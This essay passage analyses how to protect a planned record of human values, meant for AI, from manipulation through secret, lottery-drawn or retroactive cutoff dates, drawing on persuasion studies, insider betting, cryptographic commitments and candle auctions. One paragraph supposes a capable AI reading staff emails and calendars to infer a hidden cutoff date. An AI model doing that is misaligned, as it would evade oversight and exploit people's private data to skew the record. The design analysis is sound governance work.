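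Changes in beliefs about facts appear to last much longer than changes in opinions about policy. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds, answering each person's own evidence, while a control group talked with the model about something neutral. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group, on a scale of 0 to 100. Belief did not change significantly from that lower level after ten days or after two months. The estimated change at two months was close to zero, with a confidence interval of about 2.3 points either way. Even if belief had risen by 2.3 points, about 86 percent of the effect would have survived, which implies an r of about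 0.93 per month and a threshold of about 2.

Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, written for Science, reported that the paper behind this result and its analysis code had applied the screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and they still report that the effect lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments. The immediate effect therefore looks solid. The claim that it persists is a little less secure, because it comes from the first experiment and covers only two months,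 much less than a 24-month window.

It's also unclear whether the finding applies to manipulation. The conspiracy believers heard accurate arguments against a probably false belief, and facts they checked later would have supported what the AI told them. Belief in a falsehood might fade faster if people ran into corrections, or last just as long if they didn't. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI argued for conspiracy theories. The researchers told participants about the deception as soon as they had answered the final questions and gave them a second conversation that corrected the false claims, so the experiment can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

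Changes in party preference may be the most temporary of all. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the effect of conversations with the model's voice version on hypothetical party preferences was only 0.8 percent a week later. The model is old, and a more persuasive successor might have a larger lasting effect.

A value record would contain all of these. It would include people's views on particular rules for AI, which resemble the policy questions, and their beliefs about what AI systems can do or feel, which are closer to beliefs about facts. It would also include commitments such as religion and loyalty to family, for which none of these experiments provides an r. An unknown date might therefore protect some parts of the record fairly well and others hardly at all.

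The cost of a push matters as much as its persistence, and AI is likely to lower that cost. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. A company or government controlling one of those chatbots could add a persuasive slant to conversations already taking place. For such an organiser c is close to zero, and a threshold of 5.5 or even 24 is easy to meet. The researchers caution, though, that few people outside a paid survey may sit through 14 minutes of argument from a machine, which would limit the reach of a push.

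### Exams, speeding and opaque pay

Economists have studied when it helps to hide what an assessor will check. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks whether schools should announce what an exam will cover. Teachers who know what it covers will teach only that. But if the exam could cover anything, students who find learning hard may not study at all, because the reward for mastering any one topic is too small. Lazear concludes that announcing the exact requirements is better for these students.

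He uses the example of drivers who are tempted to speed. Suppose one patrol car can watch one mile of a 24-mile road, and speeding is worth $10 a mile to a driver. If the fine is $300 and the car is equally likely to be on any mile, the expected fine is $12.50 a mile, and the driver keeps to the limit all the way. If the fine is $200, the expected fine drops to $8.33 a mile, and the driver speeds all the way. The police would then do better to announce where the car is, because the driver would at least slow down for that mile.

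The police should announce the car's position when the fine is too small to deter speeding on every mile. The condition is reversed for a value record, because an unknown date spreads out a temptation rather than a punishment. Designers should publish the date when the prize is large enough to tempt an organiser in every month, as in the perverse case above.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study an employer who wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. Only the worker knows which task is easier. If the employer publishes a simple pay formula, the worker neglects the harder task. The employer can instead commit to choosing at random between two formulas, each favouring a different task, and the worker has to decide how to divide their effort before learning which applies. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of both as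 insurance. Ederer and colleagues trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not tell which part the examiners would test.

Opacity has a cost, because the worker bears more risk and the employer has to pay higher wages to make up for it. The paper proves that some transparent contract does better than the opaque one in any of these circumstances:

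- The worker has no private knowledge about which task is easier.
- The worker doesn't mind risk enough for the uncertainty to produce effort on both tasks.
- The employer has too little need for a balance between the tasks.

It also identifies three settings where the random scheme, with well-chosen weights, beats every transparent linear contract. In the first, the worker prefers one task only slightly. In the second, the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure performance with little error. In the third, spreading effort would do little to even out measurement errors, because the errors either are small or affect both tasks alike.

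Risk aversion is the condition that carries over best. The organiser in the model above cares only about the average return, which is why the unknown date and the open average came out equal. A real organiser might hate to spend a year's budget on a brief campaign with a 23 in 24 chance of achieving nothing. The unknown date deters such an organiser more than the average does. A charity that answers to its donors might well think this way, but a rich government or a church that believes souls are at stake might not.

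Unlike an employer, who must compensate workers for risk, the designers of a value record also don't need to compensate manipulators for it. But honest people bear some of the risk too, because their views might be recorded in the week after a terrorist attack or a stock-market crash. An open average would spread that risk over two years.

The need for balanced preparation in Bentham's exam does not apply well to an unknown date. His candidate learns more by studying the whole syllabus, but an organiser who campaigns through the whole calendar only exposes the public to more propaganda. Hiding which questions will count most, instead of the date, would be closer to Bentham's exam. An organiser would then have to divide the budget among many questions, and a one-point error on each of ten questions may well do less harm than a ten-point error on one.

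## Secret dates chosen by a person or body

The person or committee that picks a secret date knows it and could leak it. A date drawn by lottery after the window closes can't leak during the window, because nobody knows it yet. The model in the previous section treats both kinds of date alike, because it assumes only that organisers don't know when the record closes. With a secret date, that assumption depends on the people who know the date keeping it from organisers.

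The argument for a secret date needs four premises:

- Nobody who knows the date tells outsiders.
- Outsiders cannot work it out for themselves.
- The people who know it do not use it to time a campaign of their own.
- The date-setter does not move it after seeing the evidence.

### What the date is worth

The model gives a rough estimate of what a leaked date is worth to an organiser. The organiser whose short-lived push was worth 30 times its cost, c, made a net gain of 6c without the date and 29c with it. The date is worth the difference, 23c, or $23 million if a push costs $1 million. An organiser whose push is worth 10c would not push without the date and should be willing to pay up to 9c for it. The date is worth much less when manipulation lasts. If a push is worth 10c and has a persistence of 0.99, the date adds only about 1.1c, because a push in the first month works almost as well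 as one timed to the date.

Leaking a secret date to one side can do more harm than publishing it. Suppose two rival movements could each shift an answer by eight points, in opposite directions. If both know the date, they campaign in the same month and their effects cancel out. If only one knows, the answer is eight points off, and nobody else has a reason to look for a campaign that month.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who know the date. If each person has an independent 2 percent chance of revealing it over two years (an invented figure), the chance of a leak is 2 percent with one person and 33 percent with 20. A committee, a polling firm's managers and the staff who run the archive could easily total 20 people.

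### Insiders who bet on secret dates

Military operations are a good test of secret dates because governments guard the dates closely and insiders can now profit from them on betting sites. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged a soldier who had helped plan the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, the soldier had signed agreements not to reveal classified information. He allegedly bet about $33,000 on the betting site Polymarket, mostly on outcomes such as Maduro losing power by January 31, and made about $410,000. PBS NewsHour's *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to using Maduro raid intel* (2026) reports his plea. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) reports that a judge refused on October 26 to dismiss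 the case, which clears the way for a trial.

Three of the five charges fall under commodities law, which presumably would not apply to someone who gave a friendly campaign a cutoff date without being paid.

The soldier's case may not be isolated. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, the law professors Mitts and Ofir (2026) screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets for bets that were unusually large, well timed and profitable. They flagged 210,718 account-market pairs. The flagged traders won 69.9 percent of the time, and Mitts and Ofir estimate their anomalous profit at about $143 million. Six new accounts, for example, made roughly $1.2 million by betting that the US would strike Iran by February 28, 2026. They placed those bets in the hours before the US and Israel struck Iran that day. Many of the other flagged bets had nothing to do with a secret date, and Mitts and Ofir say they cannot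 rule out coincidence. A stricter test by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, summarised in *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), identified only 1,950 of 1.72 million accounts as possibly trading on non-public information.

Most secret dates seem to stay hidden from the betting public. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) compared 208 unscheduled geopolitical events with 51 interest-rate decisions whose dates central banks had announced. One day ahead, Polymarket prices implied at least even odds for all 51 rate decisions but for only 56 percent of the unscheduled events that people were already betting on. For military strikes, the median price implied a 32 percent chance. The contract for a strike on Iran by February 28 stood at 7 percent the day before the strike.

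Fan and colleagues also found that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned when an event would happen, rather than whether it would. For 42 events, they could calculate an expected date from prices one day beforehand, and it fell a median of 18 days after the real one. An organiser who relied on such prices would often have campaigned after the record had closed. A few large accounts seemed to have skill at timing, but their trades did not improve on forecasts based on prices. Fan and colleagues add that timing profits alone do not show that a trader knew the date.

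These findings suggest that a leaked date tends to reach a few people rather than the public. That would do little to protect a value record, since one well-funded organiser is enough to distort it. A cutoff date might also have to stay secret for two years, whereas the soldier allegedly joined the planning less than four weeks before the raid.

### Working out the date from outside

It can be hard to tell a leak from a good guess. US agencies publish economic figures at times known in advance, so only the content is secret. *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (2018) reports substantial informed trading before nine of the 20 announcements that move markets. Prices began to move in the right direction about 30 minutes early, and this movement made up about 40 percent of the total adjustment. Leaks may explain some of it, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before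 Public Releases?* (2016) describes a way to predict such movements using only information that was already public, so some traders may have analysed public data well.

Outsiders can also guess dates. American nursing homes receive unannounced inspections about once a year. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, by Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, found that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches. Patient survival follows the same pattern. *Nursing Home Quality*, a 2003 report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, classed the timing of about a third of the most recent state inspections as predictable.

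If a freeze happens only once, outsiders can't predict its date from earlier ones, but it may require visible preparations. A national survey needs interviewers, translators and a contract with a polling firm, and an archive may need new storage. Job advertisements and public tenders can reveal these preparations. Outsiders could narrow the possible dates further because a person choosing one would probably avoid major holidays and might favour the middle of the window. Someone organising a push to influence the record doesn't need the exact day. If the push's effect would fade at once, narrowing 24 possible months to four equally likely ones lowers the payoff needed to justify it from 24 times its cost to four times.

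A capable AI might combine such clues better than any human organiser could. If the date-setter's staff used the AI for email and scheduling, it might find the date in their messages or calendars. Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI can infer a hidden cutoff date. This risk matters most if the designers fear manipulation by AI systems as well as by people.

Designers can remove most of the clues to a secret cutoff date by having interviewers work and the archive copy documents every month. Once the designers revealed the date, they would discard everything collected after it. The staff would not need to know the date, and no burst of hiring would give it away. But designers who have already paid for 24 monthly surveys might prefer to average them openly, except where majority votes are close or organisers dislike gambling.

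### Committing to the date

A date-setter who can change the date afterwards can skew the record without campaigning to change people's views. Suppose support for a rule is steady, but the monthly survey figures vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of 24 figures will on average be almost four points above the true level. A date-setter who wants the record to show more support for the rule can wait until the window closes, pick the month with the highest figure, and claim to have chosen it all along.

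A commitment prevents this. It uses a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The date-setter proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the date and write it in a fixed format, such as 2028-03-14.
2. Have a computer generate a long random string, for example 64 characters drawn from the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f.
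3. Join the date and the string, and run the result through the hash function.
4. Publish the code before the window opens, in a place where nobody can change it later, such as a printed newspaper.
5. After the window closes, publish the date and the string, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the codes.

The random string keeps the date hidden. A two-year window contains only about 730 dates, so if the date-setter hashed the date alone, anyone with a laptop could hash all of them in less than a second and see which one matched. With the string, each date has about 10^77 possible codes, far too many to try. The date format matters because Americans read 03/04/2028 as March 4 and Britons read it as April 3, so the date-setter could choose between the two.

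A dishonest date-setter could still publish 24 commitment codes on obscure websites, one for each month, and later reveal only the one that suits them. That code would be genuine, and the date-setter would gain the same four points. The designers can prevent this by announcing beforehand where and when the only valid commitment will appear.

The date-setter can also refuse to reveal the date, perhaps by claiming to have lost the string. If the designers then start again with a new window, the date-setter gets a second chance at a favourable result. In the example above, someone who rejects any figure below the true level gains about 0.8 points on average. Naming a fallback date in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the date-setter could then choose between the hidden date and the fallback, and organisers would have a known date to aim at.

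### Splitting the secret

To prevent a refusal, the date-setter can divide the date and the string among several holders. In the usual method, the secret is a number, the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each holder receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the secret, but a single point is compatible with every possible secret. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that the size of a holder's number reveals nothing about the secret. To require three holders, the date-setter uses a curve instead of a line.

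The designers then have to decide how many holders must cooperate. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three shares. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee lost his share and the IACR had to void the election. heise online's *WTF* observed that requiring all three shares prevented any two trustees from colluding, which the cryptographers seem to have considered a greater danger than locking themselves out. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results* reported that the IACR will now require any two of the three shares.

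Suppose each of three holders has a 5 percent chance of losing their share of the secret and, separately, a 5 percent chance of leaking it. If all three shares are needed to open the secret, there is a 14 percent chance that it can never be opened and a 1 in 8,000 chance that the holders expose it early. If any two shares are enough, both chances are about 0.7 percent. The second arrangement looks better for a value record because designers who lost a cutoff date would have to choose a new one after seeing the evidence, whereas the IACR could hold its election again.

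### Time-locked release

A time lock would reveal the date without relying on holders picked by the date-setter. The date-setter encrypts the date and the string so that anyone can open them after a certain time. In the 1990s, cryptographers proposed doing this with puzzles that a computer could solve only after a long calculation. *Multi-Party Timed Commitments* (Doweck and Eyal, 2020) describes a later version for many participants, such as bidders in a sealed auction. It guarantees that anyone who does the computation will recover the original messages, so no participant can block the result by staying silent. But designers have to set the difficulty according to how much computing power people will have. For a two-year secret, they would have to guess two years ahead, and someone with faster machines than they expected could open it early.

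*tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) describes a system that does not need the puzzle. It uses the League of Entropy, a network whose members jointly publish a new digital signature at regular intervals. Each signature decrypts whatever people have encrypted for that interval. Anyone can see which signature will open a file, so a file set to open on the cutoff date would reveal the date. The date-setter would therefore have to choose an interval after the end of the whole window. The system also requires trust in the network, since enough dishonest members could produce a key early. Docs.rs' *tlock* warns that one version of the software has not been audited.

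A time lock guarantees that the file opens but not that it contains a date. A date-setter could lock a file of gibberish, which would have the same effect as refusing to reveal the date. Independent witnesses could check the file before the date-setter locks it, but they would also learn the date. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, could in principle show that the file holds a valid date matching the published code.

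A commitment makes a leaked date easier to sell, because the seller can show the buyer the random string and the buyer can check the date against the published code before paying. Without a commitment, the buyer has to take the seller's word for the date and worry that the date-setter will move it. The date-setter can reduce the risk of a sale by locking or splitting the string as soon as the computer has generated it and deleting the original, so that people who know the date cannot prove it. But nobody can verify that a date-setter who might want to sell the date has kept no copy.

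## Dates drawn by lot

Choosing the cutoff date by lottery prevents officials from picking one that favors a particular side. If they hold the draw before the window of possible dates opens, the result can leak, just as a committee's choice can. Holding the draw after the window closes avoids this.

Drawing the date later takes more work, because any date might be chosen and the designers must therefore collect evidence for all of them. This is fairly easy for documents, since designers can reconstruct an archive's contents on any past date if it records when each item arrived. Surveys take more work because nobody can go back and ask people what they thought on a past date.

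### What people learn by waiting

Designers could save money by running one survey, in a month drawn in advance. But a national survey is hard to hide, so until it ran, the public would know that the record was still open. With 24 equally likely months, the chance that the record closes in the coming month starts at 1 in 24. It rises to 1 in 12 after 12 months without a survey and 1 in 4 after 20, and closing is certain after 23. These rising odds allowed the organiser in the earlier model, whose short-lived push was worth six times its cost, to succeed about 21 percent of the time.

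To keep the chance constant, the designers could roll a 24-sided die on the last day of every month and close the record the first time it shows a 1. Nobody could leak the date in advance, and nobody could learn anything about it by waiting. *Statistical Constraints* (Rossi, Prestwich and Tarim, 2014) calls inspection schedules with this property "memoryless". The organiser with a push worth 6c would never make it, because in any month the push would return, on average, only a quarter of its cost.

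The die may not show a 1 in time. The chance of having no record after 24 monthly rolls is (23/24)^24, or about 36 percent, and after four years it is still 13 percent. That is a serious fault if the freeze has to come before a transition such as the arrival of superintelligence. A higher monthly chance would reduce this risk but weaken the deterrent. To cut the risk of having no record after 24 months to 1 percent, the designers would need a monthly chance of about 17.5 percent. A push that fades at once would then be worthwhile if influencing the record were worth more than 5.7 times the push's cost, instead of 24 times.

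Another option is to keep the die and force the record to close in month 24 if it is still open. Rossi and colleagues do something similar in their example plan for inspecting each of ten sites 25 times a year. The gaps between inspections must pass a statistical test for memorylessness, but none may exceed 36 days, and every site gets an inspection in the last month. These limits reveal little about the timing of any one of 25 inspections a year, but a similar limit would make a single freeze much easier to predict. The record would still be open at the start of month 24 about 38 percent of the time, and the organiser could wait until then to push. This is worse than the 21 percent under the ordinary lottery.

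A draw after the window closes avoids both problems. Every month keeps its 1 in 24 chance until it is too late to act, and a record always exists. It also works better if the transition comes early. If the transition came after month 15, the designers could draw from the 15 months already captured, whereas a single survey on a date drawn in advance would have a 9 in 24 chance of not having happened yet. At the start, the designers would need to publish the rule for an early ending. Even then, anyone who could end the window early could influence which months went into the draw.

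### From candles to blockchains

Auctioneers have used unpredictable endings since at least the fourteenth century, when candle auctions were held in France. The auctioneer lit a candle, and whoever had the highest bid when it went out won. The uncertainty was meant to prevent sniping, or bidding at the last moment so that rivals have no time to respond.

Häfner (2021) explains in *Research Update* that candle auctions often failed. Candles rarely went out early, so bidders waited until the flame began to flicker. Some tried to put it out by coughing, and people argued afterwards about who had bid last. The waiting is the most important of these problems for a value record, because everyone will wait for the end of the window unless the cutoff has a real chance of coming early.

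The candle auction returned in 2021 on Polkadot, a blockchain network (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). Polkadot auctioned a limited number of slots for parachains, which are separate blockchains that connect to the main one. Bidders did not hand over money. They offered to lock up some of their tokens for the length of the lease, and so gave up the rewards those tokens could have earned. Polkadot Wiki's *Parachain Slot Auctions* describes the procedure:

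1. For the first 42 hours, participants can bid, but nobody can win yet.
2. For the next five days, bidding continues while the network stores the leading bids at regular intervals. This ending period lasts 72,000 blocks, the batches in which the network adds entries to its ledger.
3. Bidding stops at a time that everyone knew in advance.
4. A random number then picks one moment from the ending period. Whoever was leading at that moment wins, and later bids don't count.

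The random number comes from a verifiable random function. Someone with a secret key applies the function to a public input to get the number. Outsiders can't predict it, but they can use a matching public key to check that it was calculated correctly.

Gehrlein explains in *Making History, Again* that storing the leading bids for 72,000 blocks would take up a lot of space, so only every 20th block can be drawn as the auction's end. That leaves 3,600 possible endings, about two minutes apart. The designers of a value record could save space in the same way, since they need to record opinion only as often as it is likely to change.

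### Why bidders stop waiting

In *Theoretical Analysis of Parachain Auctions*, Häfner and Stewart (2021) model two bidders who take turns in a fixed order over many rounds. The second bidder always sees the first one's bid before replying, a common problem on blockchains because pending transactions are visible before they take effect.

If the auction ends at a fixed time, both bidders do best to wait until the last round. If it ends at a random time, it may end while a bidder who waits is behind. The first bidder therefore raises the bid in steps, and the second matches each step as long as the slot is worth more to her than the price. From these replies, the first bidder learns how much the second is willing to pay.

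Early endings sometimes leave the seller with a low bid, but the pressure to bid early raises the average winning bid above what a fixed ending would bring. Häfner and Stewart show that the result approaches that of a second-price auction when there are many rounds and each is equally likely to count. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to hide what the item is worth to them, and the bidder who values it most wins.

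This theory applies imperfectly to a value record. Bids in a candle auction can only go up, so a bid placed on the first day still counts on the last unless someone beats it. In the terms of the earlier model, a bid has a persistence of 1, like a planted document, so a random ending only makes people bid sooner. An auctioneer wants earlier bids, but the designers of a value record would prefer that organisers not campaign at all.

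### How bidders behaved

In *Experimental Investigation of Parachain Auctions*, Gehrlein and Häfner (2021) planned a laboratory test and predicted that a random ending would produce more efficient results than a fixed one. They later ran it with Jörg Oechssler, an economist at Heidelberg University. The 162 students who took part bid in groups of three over ten rounds. The researchers assigned each bidder a value for the items on sale and let them chat before each auction, so they had a chance to collude.

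Each group used one of three rules. Under the candle rule, bidding lasted 60 seconds. The computer then picked a moment between the 15th and 60th seconds, and the leader at that moment won. Under the fixed rule, the leader after 60 seconds won. The third rule set a 45-second limit but added ten seconds whenever someone placed a new highest bid.

Bids rose early under the candle rule, as the theory predicts. But the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the three rules in efficiency or in revenue relative to the bidders' values. The experiment does not support the prediction that a random ending beats a fixed one, though with 54 groups divided among three rules, it could have missed a modest difference.

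Bidders made fewer collusive agreements under the candle rule, which is good for a seller because collusion keeps prices low. The same effect might be bad for a value record, where the equivalent of collusion is an agreement between rival movements to hold back their campaigns. The designers would probably welcome such an agreement.

Other experiments are more favourable to candle auctions. *A comparison of Candle Auctions and Hard Close Auctions with Common Values* reports that when items were worth the same to every bidder, sellers did better with a candle auction than with a fixed ending. Füllbrunn and Sadrieh (2006), in *Sudden Termination Auctions*, studied a version in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Theory predicts that people in this version will bid the full amount the item is worth to them whenever the current round might be the last, and Gehrlein and Häfner say the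 results largely confirmed this.

Gehrlein, Häfner and Oechssler analysed 70 real auctions held between June 2022 and August 2024, 15 on Polkadot and 55 on Kusama, a sister network where developers try out new features. They excluded auctions with fewer than two bidders and those in which projects had raised tokens from the public.

| Average over the auctions | Polkadot | Kusama |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bid, as a share of the bid that led at the very end | 83.9% | 77.7% |
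| Winner's highest bid at any time, as a share of the bid that led at the very end | 97.4% | 89.9% |

Halfway through, the leading bid had reached about 80 percent of its eventual maximum. Bidders evidently understood that an early moment might decide the auction. The winners were usually projects that would have won, or nearly won, with a fixed ending, but the sellers secured fewer tokens than the final bids offered. These results don't prove that the random ending helped, because neither network ran comparable auctions with a fixed ending. The researchers also had to treat each project's highest bid as a measure of what the slot was worth to that project.

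Most of this evidence comes from people connected to Polkadot. Häfner and Gehrlein worked for the Web3 Foundation, which supports the network. Oechssler wrote in his funding request that the foundation's researchers had approached him, and a grant from the network's treasury paid for the experiment. The team published the unimpressive comparison between the three rules, which is some reassurance. Polkadot retired its candle auctions in October 2024.

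Some stock exchanges also use random endings, though over minutes instead of days. Hong Kong's closing auction stops at an unpredictable moment within its last two minutes, so a trader can't be sure of moving the closing price with an order in the final second. Such a short interval does little to deter a trader who can afford to leave a large order in place for two minutes. Similarly, a random cutoff within a 24-month window does little to deter a movement that has the money to campaign throughout it.

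### Winning by a few hours

The first Polkadot auction, in November 2021, was a close contest between two projects, Acala and Moonbeam, whose supporters locked up a combined 68.3 million tokens. Acala led for 61.29 percent of the ending period and won. According to Gehrlein, Moonbeam would have won if the draw had picked a block about three and a half hours later.

The random ending changed the result of Kusama's ninth auction. The draw picked a moment about 36 hours into the five-day ending period, and according to Polkadot Wiki, the highest bidder over the full auction did not win.

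Such results are tolerable when another auction is coming. Moonbeam kept its supporters' tokens committed and won the second slot a week later without serious competition. But a group that happens to be unpopular in the month drawn for a record of human values may get no second chance.

### Drawing the moment of a vote

Public votes are more like a value record than auctions are, because they register what people want rather than what they will pay. Holders of Polkadot's tokens vote on spending and on changes to the network. A proposal with enough support enters a confirmation period and must keep that support until the end. Opponents can therefore wait until the last minutes and defeat it before its supporters notice. Schraepen (2025) complained in *Sniping a proposal during Confirmation Period* that his own proposal had failed this way by 0.1 percent.

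Subsquare's *Changing the curves of the referendums* argues that extending the period from 24 hours to seven days protected against late votes in favour but gave opponents much longer to defeat a proposal.

In *RFC-0120*, Dorado and Olano (2024) proposed a candle ending instead. Voting would stop at the end of the confirmation period, and the network would then wait for a random number that nobody could have known earlier. This number would determine which moment in the period counted, and the proposal would pass if it had enough support at that moment. Opponents who took the lead only in the last hour of a seven-day period would have a 1 in 168 chance of success. To improve their chances, they would have to vote earlier, which would give supporters time to respond.

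A value record could also benefit from that time to respond. Organisers who can't save their campaign for the final month have to run it earlier, when rivals and journalists have time to see and answer it.

The proposal also has a weakness that a value record would share. Suppose someone discovers on the last day of voting that a software change has a dangerous flaw, and most voters sensibly turn against it. The draw would probably pick an earlier day, and the change would pass. Dorado and Olano concede that their method can't distinguish a genuine change of mind from an attack and treats both as potential attacks.

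Nobody appears to have used the method in a binding vote on Kusama or Polkadot. An early sketch, *Implementing Candle Auctions on Referenda's Confirmation Period*, proposed introducing it on Kusama and then perhaps on Polkadot. Polkassembly's *Retroactive funding* (2024) shows that Kusama's treasury awarded 200 of the network's tokens for writing the code, which its supporters intended to test first in a smaller community. The Dorado and Olano proposal was still a draft in January 2026. There is thus no evidence yet of how voters would behave under a random ending. One reply to Schraepen again suggested candle endings, along with the open alternative of adding up the votes every hour, which is a form of averaging.

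### An unlucky month

A fair draw can still pick an unrepresentative month. If a terrorist attack shifts answers about surveillance by eight points for two months, the draw has a 1 in 12 chance of putting the full eight-point error into the record.

Ordinary sampling error grows too. If Anthropic's American survey were spread over 24 months, only the roughly 2,170 answers from the drawn month would count. On an evenly divided question, the margin of error would be about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the whole sample (at 95 percent confidence, ignoring weighting). The designers would have paid for almost 50,000 interviews they did not use.

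Designers could draw five months instead of one and average them. Each month would still carry an average weight of 1/24, so a push would have the same expected value wherever the reward is proportional to the shift in the record. A one-month, eight-point panic would have a 5 in 24 chance of causing a 1.6-point error, instead of a 1 in 24 chance of causing an eight-point error. As designers draw more months, the result gets closer to an open average and the lottery loses more of its advantage on closely divided majority votes.

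Drawing a separate month for each question would preserve that advantage. In a survey of 240 questions, about ten would come from any given month, so one month of panic could not distort the whole record. But an organiser with a broad campaign would be fairly sure of affecting about ten questions, which would appeal more to anyone who dislikes gambling. Answers to related questions might also conflict because they came from different months. For example, people could appear to support a ban but oppose any means of enforcing it.

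### Rigging the draw

A participant could interfere with the random number used to pick the month. Suppose that several bodies each contribute a number and a computer combines them. Whoever contributes last can work out the result first and, if it is unwelcome, claim a technical failure. If the others then draw again without that body, it gets a second chance. A body that would be happy with five of the 24 months could raise its chance of getting one of them from 21 percent to 37 percent. Blockchain developers call this kind of interference a grinding attack, and Cardano's *CIP 0161* proposes stronger protection against it.

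A public source of randomness that the designers don't control is safer. Before the window opens, they could announce that they will use the first signature the League of Entropy publishes after a certain time. They would treat the signature as a large number, divide it by 24 and use the remainder to pick the month. Anyone could repeat the calculation. The time must fall after the last survey has closed, and the announcement must specify every detail so that the date-setter has nothing left to choose. As with a time lock, the designers would still have to trust the network's members not to produce the signature early.

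### Pressure to draw again

Even an honest draw settles the matter only if people accept the result. Häfner describes the 1608 candle auction of the library of Gian Vincenzo Pinelli, a scholar in Padua and a mentor of Galileo. The widow of Pinelli's heir was selling the library, but she was unhappy with the price and refused to hand over some of the books. The buyer's agent accepted worse terms to avoid a long legal fight.

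Häfner argues that a blockchain solves this problem because a program can transfer the item and the payment automatically as soon as the auction has a winner. No such program binds the designers of an AI, who could always retrain the system on a different month.

The temptation to draw again would be strong, because evidence from the other 23 months would already exist. Anyone who disliked the result could point to a month that would have given a better one, and after a terrorist attack or a market crash they would have a reasonable argument. Whoever could grant a second draw would gain the same advantage as the contributor who fakes a technical failure.

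Destroying the records from the unused months would remove the alternatives, but then nobody could check whether the chosen month was unusual. A better protection is to set a rule in advance for excluding months, one that needs no judgement. For example, a computer could discard the three months whose answers to each question were furthest from the median, then draw from the remaining 21. This would remove the effects of many short panics and some short campaigns. It would not satisfy people who lost because of ordinary variation between months, and they could still point to the 20 other months.

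## Retroactive cutoff dates

A cutoff date chosen by lottery still gives organisers time to campaign, but a retroactive date has already passed when they learn of it. If the designers announced today that nothing later than December 31, 2019 would count, a campaign started now would have no effect.

A retroactive cutoff date protects the record however long a campaign's effects last. An unknown date does little against a campaign with lasting effects (an r of 0.99), because the organiser can start early and wait. But if the date has already passed when the campaign starts, even converting people for life won't change the record. The designers also have no date to keep secret, since they may not choose it until the day they announce it.

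The argument assumes that nobody saw the freeze coming, that the date will not move, and that whoever set the date did not choose it because of what people believed at the time. It also assumes that nobody can forge evidence about the past, which depends on how well the archive is sealed. Cryptocurrency projects, parliaments and company boards have all set cutoff dates that had already passed, and their experience gives some idea of how the first three assumptions can fail.

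### Giveaways and the people who wait for them

Uniswap is an exchange where people trade cryptocurrencies through programs on the Ethereum blockchain. On September 16, 2020, its developers gave away a new token, UNI. Uniswap Labs' *Introducing UNI* (2020) explains that every address (an account on the blockchain) that had used the exchange before September 1 could claim 400 tokens, which were soon worth more than $1,000. People who first used the exchange after the giveaway was announced were too late to qualify. The list held 251,534 addresses, including about 12,000 whose only transactions had failed.

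In the industry, such a giveaway is called an airdrop, and the copy of past activity that decides who qualifies is called a snapshot. *Quest Love* (2025) describes a blockchain loyalty programme in which participants earned points by completing set tasks. When the project announced an airdrop and said that it had already taken the snapshot, participation immediately fell by 29.5 percent. The fall is consistent with the argument, but most of the activity continued. Some participants may have had other reasons to carry on, and others may have hoped for a second snapshot.

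That hope spread as retroactive snapshots became common. Half of the twelve notable airdrops between 2014 and 2022 were retrospective, according to *Navigating the Research Landscape of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023). People began to use new services in case a snapshot was coming, a practice known as farming. Messias, Yaish and Livshits examined nine large giveaways in *Airdrops* (2023) and concluded that even platforms without an airdrop attracted users who expected one later.

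Luo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms*, traced the timing of this farming. They examined 150 groups of addresses that users of Hop Protocol, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, had reported as farmers, and searched each group for chains of transfers that were close together in time and almost identical in value. These chains spiked in December 2021 and January 2022, when the press was reporting rumours of airdrops, months before Hop announced its rules in May 2022. At a similar service, LayerZero, the chains spiked after an airdrop was announced in December 2023, months before the snapshot of May 1, 2024. The average transfer also became much smaller, as one would expect from people who wanted a history of use and had no money to move. The data cover only reported farmers, so they don't measure how much of all activity was farming.

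Farming was financially risky. Luo and colleagues estimate that, if nobody had caught them, 104 of the 150 Hop groups would have made a profit and the other 46 would have paid more in fees than they received.

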